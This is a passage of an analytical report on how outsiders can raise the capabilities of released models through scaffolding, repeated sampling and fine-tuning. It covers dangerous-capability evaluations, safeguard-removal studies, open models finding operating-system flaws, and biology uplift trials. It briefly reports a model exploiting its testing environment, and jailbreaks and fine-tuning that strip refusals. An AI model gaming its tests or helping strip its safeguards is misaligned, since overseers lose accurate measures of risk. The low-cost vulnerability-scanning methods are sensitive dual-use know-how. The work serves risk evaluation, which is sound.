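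METR's remaining concern was the threshold for High, because OpenAI has not published clear criteria for when a model reaches it, such as which expert baselines the model must beat. OpenAI describes the decision as holistic. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasons for them.

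Suppose an outside researcher shows that a better scaffold adds eight points on ProtocolQA. Without knowing the threshold, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether those eight points would have changed the decision.

### Whether OpenAI tried hard enough

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues also judged the marginal risk to be small, since the model mostly scored below o3 and close to other open-weight models. They chose reinforcement learning as the most suitable method for an adversary, but had also looked for an easier way to improve the model. OpenAI had reduced the amount of biology in its training data, so an outsider might improve it by restoring that data. But o4-mini, which had no such reduction, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests, so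 restoring the data seemed unlikely to bring a quick improvement.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tentatively supported the release of gpt-oss but did not think OpenAI's tests had ruled out High capability in biology. Greenblatt put the chance that the model met that standard at about 25%. Part of Greenblatt's objection was that OpenAI had done a reasonable job for a low or moderate amount of elicitation work, but had not carried out a research program on how to get the most out of a model in biology. Greenblatt did accept the evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open-weight models.

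I think the objection is correct about absolute risk, though it does not show that more effort would have found much more capability. The paper's limitations section largely supports it, listing several ways to raise the scores further, including agents that delegate to subagents, specialized software, combinations with other models, and using an AI judge to choose the best of several answers. A seven-figure training budget does not make up for leaving these out. The paper's case about marginal risk is stronger, because the same improvements would probably help rival models too.

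### Later tests of open-weight models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety research group, published a tool for a related purpose shortly before the gpt-oss study. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, observe that developers usually test only the version of a model that has its safeguards intact. Their toolkit removes the safeguards and compares the two versions. It estimates "effective dangerous capabilities" as

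accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects × share of harmful requests the model complies with

The safety gap is the difference in a model's accuracy multiplied by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests, before and after its safeguards are removed. In tests on Llama 3 models, accuracy in biology ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing safeguards barely changed it. Compliance was under 5% in most models before removal and rose to as much as 95% after. For a model with 85% accuracy, an increase in compliance from 5% to 95% would raise the product from 0.04 to 0.81.

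Nearly all of the safety gap is therefore a change in willingness, whereas headroom is a change in what a willing model can do. The toolkit cannot detect headroom from search because it takes the model's answer to each multiple-choice question from the probabilities of a single token, with no reasoning, tools or second attempt. In addition, a model that always complies but guesses at random among the four options would have 25% accuracy and so score 0.25.

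Tests with the toolkit showed that removing safeguards by fine-tuning typically made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 points worse, although multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. A developer that removes a model's refusals clumsily may therefore run its worst-case tests on a weaker model than the one outsiders will use.

The American company Thinking Machines released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026 and a smaller version two weeks later. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, tests by four outside organizations and a fine-tuning study meant to reveal worst-case capabilities. FAR.AI ran the outside tests for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In the fine-tuning study, the company trained both models to comply with harmful requests. It does not report training them to be better at biology or hacking, so this was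 a narrower test than OpenAI's. The altered models remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives no token budgets, numbers of attempts or scaffold comparisons for the dangerous-capability tests. It gives more detail about tests of ordinary abilities. It labels the score on a command-line benchmark "best harness", and reports that Inkling scored 29.7% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 46.0% on the exam with tools. The two sets of questions may differ somewhat, but the 16-point gap suggests how much tools can improve a model's performance without any change to its weights.

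Outsiders may prefer Inkling-Small to the larger Inkling for search. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that the smaller model uses 12 billion parameters for each token, compared with Inkling's 41 billion, and scores slightly higher on two coding benchmarks. An outsider could therefore make roughly three times as many attempts with the same amount of computation. Comparing the two models at a fixed amount of computation, instead of one attempt each, would show whether this makes Inkling-Small more dangerous than Inkling.

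DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 on August 13, 2026, according to the news report *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) followed fifteen weeks later, too late to prevent the release, though it could inform decisions about the next model. DeepSeek paid for the work at a price fixed in advance. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the company agreed not to review, change or block the findings.

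Concordia tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro through the model's online interface, with and without extra guardrails, and compared it with its predecessor and three other models. It found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it covered. V4 Pro could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Attempts to bypass its safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

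Those attempts looked for prompts that the model would obey, so they measured the strength of the safeguards. Concordia's summary mentions no fine-tuning and no variation in token budget, number of attempts or agent design. Testers using an online interface can't change the weights, but they can still use search, which needs only more calls to the model. The finding that the model can't complete an attack is hard to compare with AISI's results without a stated budget.

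Concordia AI checked its logs for refusals, signs that the model recognized a test, and shortcuts. It noticed some tendency for the model to search for answers directly or exploit the testing environment. These checks make the measured score more trustworthy, which helps with the part of a safety margin that covers measurement error, but they can't measure how much the score would rise with a better agent.

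The tests differ as follows in what they changed:

| Test | Weights | Attempts or voting | Token budget | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, biology | Refusals removed, skills trained | Voting on one test | Not varied | With and without a browser |
| gpt-oss, hacking | Refusals removed, skills trained | Repeated attempts | Not varied | Brief trials |
| Safety Gap Toolkit | Refusals removed | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied |
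| Inkling and Inkling-Small | Refusals removed | No variation reported | No variation reported | No variation reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | No change reported | Varied jailbreaks only | No variation reported | Guardrails on and off |

### When fine-tuning can stand in for later search

Training and repeated sampling can partly replace each other. If training raises a model's success rate on a task from 5% to 60%, the original model needs about 18 attempts to match the trained model's chance of success in one. When success is rare, multiplying the success rate by ten has about the same effect as making ten times as many attempts. A developer that tests a heavily trained model has therefore accounted for some of the sampling that outsiders might do with the original weights.

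Testing a trained model allows for outsiders' search only to the extent that training raised the success rate. Suppose the original model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the trained one once in a hundred. Twelve attempts with the trained model have an 11% chance of at least one success, while an outsider who makes a thousand attempts with the original model has a 63% chance. In OpenAI's hacking tests, training hardly changed the success rate, so testing the trained model allowed for almost no search.

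Fine-tuning is a better substitute for search where search adds little. Extra samples are of limited use when there is no way to check the answer. If a live system locks an intruder out after one failure, the success rate of the first attempt matters most, and training can raise that rate directly. An attacker with a copy of the system to practice on may still gain from search.

It is a poor substitute on tasks where an agent can start again and tell when it has succeeded, such as looking for flaws in downloaded software, and on long tasks that a small token budget cuts off. Training may help a model use its tokens more efficiently, but it doesn't remove the token limit.

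Outsiders can also download a fine-tuned version of a model and run it many times in a better scaffold, so the fine-tuned model's score in a simple scaffold is only a lower bound on what it can do. The gains from fine-tuning and scaffolding won't necessarily add up. If fine-tuning makes a model's attempts more alike, the original model might overtake the fine-tuned one when both get many attempts. A developer would have to test both versions with few attempts and with many to find out.

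Training before release cannot include the tools and models that appear afterwards. OpenAI's tests on simulated networks give some idea of what these might add. Models that scored zero on their own could make progress when given hints about what to try, and an outsider could get similar advice from a stronger model built into the scaffold. A developer can test this by having the strongest available model write the plan for the one it is about to release, though the result would be a fair estimate only for the day of release.

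## What outsiders achieved with models already released

The gap between an older model's first published score and the best score outsiders later reached with the same weights shows how much headroom remained after the first score. Several of the best-documented cases involve hosted models, which are not open-weight. Their users could not have changed the weights, so these cases are still clean evidence about search.

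### Puzzles with a built-in check

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle has a few examples, usually three, of an input grid and its output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Ryan Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes a search that Greenblatt built about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

GPT-4o first wrote about 5,000 Python programs per puzzle, each an attempt to implement the puzzle's rule. Greenblatt's scaffold ran them on the examples, picked the 12 most promising and showed GPT-4o what each had produced. GPT-4o then wrote about 3,000 revised programs. The scaffold took a vote among those that got every example right and submitted up to three answers. The examples were a built-in but imperfect check, since a wrong rule can also fit three examples.

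The first prompt, with 1,024 programs per puzzle, solved 25% of the puzzles, and the full method solved 50%. Doubling the number of programs alone added about 3 percentage points. Greenblatt estimates that the first prompt would have needed 1.5 million programs per puzzle to reach 50%. By that estimate, six days of work on prompts, grid formats and the revision step raised the score as much as 180 times more sampling would have. A developer that extrapolated only from the first prompt's results would have thought reaching 50% was far too expensive for most users.

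The 50% comes from 100 public puzzles and has a standard error of 5 points. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, reports Greenblatt's score as 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle. The smaller search could explain most of the difference, since halving the number of programs twice would lower the score by about 6 points.

A person who understood the puzzles designed the method, so the result is only partly due to GPT-4o. That matters for judging GPT-4o's intelligence but not for estimating headroom, because outsiders will bring their own understanding too. A more relevant concern is Greenblatt's warning that this kind of effort could greatly raise ARC-AGI scores without carrying over to more realistic tasks.

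In 2025 ARC Prize introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. On November 20, two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the startup Poetiq announced a system built on that model. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), the system scored 54% on puzzles that the organizers keep off the internet, at $30.57 per puzzle. Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's version for longer reasoning, had scored 45% at $77.16. ARC Prize listed 37.6%, by Claude Opus 4.5, as the best verified score for a commercial model without such a system. Gemini 3 Pro alone presumably scored no higher, which would mean Poetiq's system added at least 16 points.

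Other search methods did almost as well with the same model. *EvoX* (2026) reports 51% for its own method and 45% for an existing one, OpenEvolve, with 30 rounds of search per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls such refinement loops the defining theme of 2025. But the advantage over plain models didn't last long. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, gives 54.2% for the newer GPT-5.2 Pro on its own.

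### Proofs that the model checks itself

A mathematical proof has no worked examples to test it against. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the model as its own verifier. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a proof and tries to improve it. The same model, with a different prompt, then grades the proof strictly and lists its errors and gaps. The model revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the grader five times.

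MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 31.6% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, after the model chose the best of its 32 attempts at each problem. Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five of the six problems with the same model. (They report this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.) The pipeline also solved five problems with Grok-4 and five with GPT-5, and it failed on the sixth problem with all three models.

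The baseline already included 32 samples, so the pipeline's gain came mainly from other sources, including revision, stricter checking and a larger token budget. The first draft almost always used up the model's limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens, and each later step provided a new allowance. In the earliest version, Huang and Yang also gave the model hints on two problems, such as to try induction. They later solved both without hints, using more compute.

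A second contest provides better evidence. After Huang and Yang published their code, MathArena ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. With the scaffold, the model scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants. Alone, it scored 57.7%, enough for 92nd. The test was stronger evidence because an independent group ran it and nobody could have tuned the model or the scaffold to problems that did not yet exist.

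Developers can later train a model to work in the same way. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) applies Huang and Yang's setup to open models, with up to 30 cycles of solving, checking and revising. It also trains its own model on the same kind of proof repair. A newer model's first score may therefore already include some of the gain that once came from a scaffold.

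### Two gains with open weights

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), all at Nvidia, tested gpt-oss-120b, the model in OpenAI's worst-case study. They used the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest with six problems worth 600 points in total. They split the problems into 39 subtasks and had the model write 5,000 programs for each. Their scaffold ran the programs on inputs the model had written and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. The model then compared programs from different groups in a tournament. The scaffold submitted the winners to the contest's grader, up to the human contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem.

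About two months after the model's release, this method scored 447 points, enough for a gold medal. With 50 programs per subtask instead of 5,000, it scored 332. Picking programs at random from the full 5,000 scored 300, and ranking the groups by majority vote scored 314, so the extra samples helped little without the tournament. The whole run used about 14.6 billion tokens, which would cost less than $2,800 at the $0.19 per million output tokens that Stanislav Fort's *System Over Model* (2026) lists for gpt-oss-120b.

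The largest gain comes from formal mathematics. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, gave four models 50 university competition problems from PutnamBench. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The researchers compared direct questions, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and their own workflow built on Codex. In the workflow, one session writes a proof, a separate session reviews it, and the first session revises it until the proof passes both the review and the Lean check. The researchers call these results provisional:

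| Model | Direct question | Codex | Full workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 | 4 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 3 | 46 | 50 |

With Codex alone, Kimi K3 scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro and far below GPT-5.6. With the full workflow, Kimi K3 came within three problems of GPT-5.6, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved only nine more problems than it had with Codex alone. OpenAI's models may work better with OpenAI's agent, but that can't fully explain Kimi K3's low Codex score, because the workflow also runs on Codex.

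The workflow also used more computation than the single agent. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 for 150 hours on another set of Lean problems. Codex alone stopped improving after about 30 hours, with 34 of 100 problems solved, while the workflow solved 63. The workflow can also look up lemmas from earlier accepted proofs. If a stronger model wrote some of those lemmas, part of a weaker model's gain comes from the stronger model, although an outsider could use a stronger model's lemmas in the same way.

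### Small open models and the Mythos flaws

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and it restricted access to the model. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, responded by testing much smaller models, most of them open-weight, on two of the flaws Anthropic had described.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that all eight models recognized a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only gpt-oss-120b fully worked out a subtler one in OpenBSD. AISLE had given the models the function that contained the flaw, with background information and sometimes a hint about what to consider. Critics objected that this showed the models where to look, and Fort accepts that the results are therefore an upper bound on what the models would find in an independent scan. Most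 of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, and only gpt-oss-120b correctly called it safe in all three runs.

The code-scanning company Semgrep tested the objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Semgrep gave whole files to three leading closed models and two that it classes as open-source, running each model eight times per flaw. No model found either flaw reliably. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, the models did much better, and all three closed models identified the FreeBSD flaw in every run.

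Fort then built a scanner that goes through every file in a codebase, so nobody has to choose the right one. For each file, a model writes a short briefing, looks for flaws and rechecks its findings over several rounds. Fort found that gpt-oss-120b, given the full 1,653-line file, detected the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs and raised no false alarm about it on the repaired version. The smaller gpt-oss-20b detected it in two of three runs and Qwen3-32B in one. This answers the objection for the FreeBSD flaw, although the prompts focus on memory errors, the broad class it belongs to. Fort does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

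Fort also scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model. Hundreds of candidate bugs remained after the automatic checks. Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and some were real, including a memory error about 26 years old. When Fort gave gpt-oss-120b the file containing that error, the model found it in all four runs. All these experiments together cost under $100 in model fees, not counting the review work.

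*System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar's independent repetition, applied Fort's scanner to about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B. At first both missed the known flaw. In repeated runs on the relevant code, Gemma found it 17 times out of 17, and gpt-oss-20b's finding survived the rechecks 11 times out of 14. False alarms were the bigger problem, and they add to the reviewing work. Of the 30 findings from the first Gemma run, only one was a real defect, and it was not the known flaw. Clearbluejar then added a stage to check whether an attacker could reach each flaw, which cut the list from 30 to 5. When clearbluejar fed in the known flaw separately, it passed this stage all five times. The project cost about $12.

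Nobody had previously published a score for gpt-oss-120b on this task, so the size of the gain is unknown. OpenAI had tested the model eight months earlier on hacking puzzles and simulated networks, but not on scanning an operating system file by file. Outsiders may therefore find uses that a developer never tested, as well as raise a model's scores on the developer's own tests. Fort did not test whether the open models could turn a flaw into a working attack.

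### The gains side by side

| Model and test | Earlier and later score | Gain | Time since release | Cost of later result | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI | 25% to 50% | 25 points | About 1 month | About 8,000 programs per puzzle | Worked examples |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, university mathematics contest | 57.7% to 94.5% | 37 points | About 4 months | Not reported | The same model |
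| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | At most 37.6% to 54% | At least 16 points | 2 days | About $30 per puzzle | Worked examples |
| gpt-oss-120b, programming olympiad | 332 to 447 out of 600 | 19% of all points | About 2 months | Under $2,800 | The same model, then the contest grader |
| Kimi K3, PutnamBench | 4 to 47 out of 50 | 86 points | Within the same year | Not reported | Lean proof checker |
| gpt-oss-120b, FreeBSD flaw | No earlier score; found in 3 of 3 runs | Unknown | 8 months | Under $100 for all of Fort's tests | The same model, then people |

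The two gains are measured from different starting points. GPT-4o's starting score of 25% already came from generating a thousand programs per puzzle, and Kimi K3 was already running in a working coding agent when it solved its four problems. Both gains would probably be larger if measured from a single direct answer.

### What is missing from the record

People tend to publish results for scaffolds that appear to work. Suppose twenty teams each try a useless scaffold on a 100-puzzle test where chance shifts scores by about 5 points. On average, the best of the twenty will appear to gain 9 points, and that team is the most likely to publish.

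Headroom depends only on the best scaffold, so leaving out weaker ones for the same task does little harm. Reports also rarely include tasks on which every scaffold failed, which is a more serious problem. Fort is unusually open about choosing which results to report. AISLE had found 15 flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL, and the simple scanner reliably detected only a handful. Fort reported detailed results for the flaw it detected most reliably.

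*HoF-Bench* (2026), AISLE's later benchmark, is broader but has a similar limit. A minimal scanner using open-weight or small closed models found up to 65 of 95 real flaws (68%). However, the models were told which files to examine, and AISLE's own AI had discovered all 95 flaws, so the 68% doesn't apply to flaws that AI tends to miss. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports a rare weak result from a scanner built around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters. The model identified at most four of nine planted flaws from the source code, and the same setup sometimes found none. Without human help, it confirmed none of the nine by crashing the program.

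Other omissions make the gains look too small. Criminals and intelligence agencies have reasons not to publish a scaffold that helps them break into systems, and companies may keep their best methods secret. The best public result in hacking is therefore a lower bound on what somebody has achieved.

Leaked test questions can inflate a gain even when the weights are older than the test. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b months before Anthropic described the FreeBSD flaw, so the model could not have learned about it in training, but the people who later wrote the prompts knew what they were looking for. On ARC-AGI, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that only 11 of 82 papers gave scores on both the public puzzles and the organizers' restricted set. Scores on the restricted set were 10.8% lower on average and 37.8% lower in the worst case. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another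 casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq scored 75% with GPT-5.2 after changing its prompt and code, but such a result is hard to judge because it is for the public set.

Tuning adds to the problem. Greenblatt tried out ideas on 100 public test puzzles and reported results on different ones, which is good practice, but a method tuned to one set can still do much worse on a harder one. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) reports that an evolutionary search a researcher named Berman built around Grok-4 solved 79.6% of ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzles, and 29.4% of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

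The record also covers too little time to show what several years of steady work on GPT-4o would have achieved, because researchers usually move to a newer model within months. An attacker who can switch to a better open-weight model has little reason to do that work either. Gains found years after release matter more when a model remains the best one available to download.

### What a developer can take from these cases

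Much of the measured improvement was already possible when the models were released. Greenblatt needed six days, and Poetiq announced its result after two, so these gains did not depend on years of progress in tools. A developer could find similar gains by giving a small team a few weeks with the finished model, or by paying outside specialists to compete for the highest score.

The largest gains came where answers were easy to check, and the largest of all came with the Lean checker, the most reliable verifier in the table. The main exception is Huang and Yang's pipeline, which improved a model's proofs using only the model's own criticism. A developer could sort its dangerous-capability tests by how easily an outsider could check the answers, and put most of its search effort into the tests whose answers are easiest to check.

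The cases are too few and too varied to supply a standard allowance. The same workflow added 43 problems to Kimi K3's score and 9 to DeepSeek V4 Pro's, so an average would have been badly wrong for both. Nor is the largest known gain a safe upper limit. Even if the five measured gains were a random sample, the next case would have a one in six chance of exceeding them all. (Whether past gains can still support a forecast is a question for the section on forecasting.)

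Only one of the six cases concerns a potentially dangerous capability, and that work was defensive. None involves biology or chemistry. A developer should not assume that biological capability would rise by similar amounts, because checking a laboratory procedure can take days of skilled work, whereas a computer can quickly check a grid puzzle or a formal proof. The mathematics and programming results are a closer guide to possible gains in finding flaws in downloaded software, where attempts are also easy to repeat and check.

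## Trials with human users in biology

In mathematics and programming, a search can check a model's candidate answer almost immediately and at negligible cost. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If a model's laboratory plans worked 1% of the time, a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 300 attempts. A computer might test 300 short programs in minutes, but 300 laboratory tests would take almost three years if each took two weeks and a person could run four at once.

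A failed experiment is also weak evidence against the plan, because the person may have carried it out badly. If a plan has a 50% chance of being right, and a beginner succeeds with a right plan 20% of the time, one failure lowers that chance only to 44%. Without a quick way to check answers, sampling more of them may add little, as when OpenAI's voting results on biology questions stayed flat and HealthBench scores plateaued early.

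In biology, a person usually has to choose what to ask, notice wrong answers and do the physical work. A test of the model alone leaves all this out, so researchers also run uplift trials, which compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word "uplift" because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.)

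### 153 novices in a real laboratory

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone got four hours of training in using AI, then worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

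The five tasks used harmless materials to model steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

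| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest (p = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture difference was significant, at 80% with AI and 63% without, but the researchers did not correct for comparing several tasks. People with AI also tended to get further in tasks they didn't finish. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

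The trial had little statistical power because so few people finished. Its designers had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing (which would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

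Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not make the average novice several times more successful, but a modest benefit remains quite likely.

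Results also varied widely between people. About nine people in the internet group succeeded at virus production, and five of them also completed cloning, which only 18% of the whole group managed. A talented novice may get much further than the trial's average participant.

### Trials with written and computer tasks

AI has made a much bigger difference in trials without laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 with programming experience worked on the coding and long-form tasks, typically one each. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure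 is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to 17%, or roughly 3.4 times.

AI did not help on a long virology design task, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, which may have removed much of the benefit of having a model. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Anthropic has run several trials of its own. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes how the company gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts then graded the plans. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers trials in which people with PhD-level training wrote virology protocols. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of that card, protocols written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures,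 compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

The table also includes two small laboratory pilots, one by Anthropic and one at Los Alamos National Laboratory:

| Trial | Participants | Type of work | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory | 5.2% and 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 novices | Laboratory | No significant difference |
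| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 people | Basic laboratory tasks | No sign of a benefit; both groups did well |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | About 17% and 5% accuracy |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plans | Much higher scores, fewer critical failures |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | Written protocols | Average scores of 0.64 and 0.37 out of 1 |

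The laboratory trials in the table mostly tested inexperienced people on basic skills, so they give little information about experts. Developers of open-weight models have published even less. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI.

### Why high test scores did not carry over

Models had already overtaken experts on automated tests when the Active Site trial began. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists scored 22.1% within their own areas of expertise. Mythos Preview later reached 57%. Epoch AI found that models also quickly rose well above expert scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

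In a note for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, writes that developers making release decisions could use the tests to help rule out danger as long as models scored below experts, but that a high score doesn't show a model is dangerous. Participants in the trial could use OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on such questions, but finished no more often than people without it.

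Novices using a model can do worse than the model's own test scores suggest. One likely reason is that experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognize a wrong answer. The gap appeared even without laboratory work in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, where novices with AI scored 25% on a molecular biology test and the best model alone scored 49%. An interface that helped users get the model's best answer could almost double their score without changing the weights.

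The tests also tend to leave out the messier parts of laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw results, because tests built from published charts may miss failed experiments and ambiguous images. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked them what experiment to run next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. A scaffold that supplied such hints might raise the score considerably, but its author would need to know which hint to give.

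### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

People disagreed about why the novices in the Active Site trial failed. Later models and scaffolds might help if the problem was bad advice from the models, but would not help much if it was a lack of hands-on skill.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND of participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The analysis focused on one step of the cloning task, choosing pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, which people can do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and used them. Only 29 people had used a combination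 and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

If all 60 people who requested any materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed cloning, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and a scaffold could have caught some of them by checking the choice of materials in software.

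There is also a strong case that physical limits will remain. Only 18% of the AI group succeeded at virus production, so perfect advice on cloning alone could not have raised completion of all three core tasks above 18%. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video conveys technique better than text. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

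The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. A better scaffold does not provide equipment or practice. But hands-on skill was sometimes easier to acquire than experts had assumed. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which many had expected to require a mentor. The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations, in which better advice would help until physical skill or materials became the main limit.

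### How far the result limits later risk

Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst case or what people could do with additional scaffolding and tools. The trial tested people with only a short training course, using mid-2025 models through ordinary chat interfaces. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can use photographs to help work out what went wrong. Since the trial, developers have built biology-specific systems such as Biomni Lab, which makes fewer errors in analyzing sequences and writing protocols.

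Participants who used AI more heavily were not significantly more successful at cell culture, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Better guidance might matter more than additional time using a chatbot.

Righetti notes that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful, so a trial at release could underestimate its later effect. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, but only for releases that developers can reverse. An open-weight release can't be reversed, so its developer would need the result beforehand, which is difficult to arrange. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while participants were in the laboratory.

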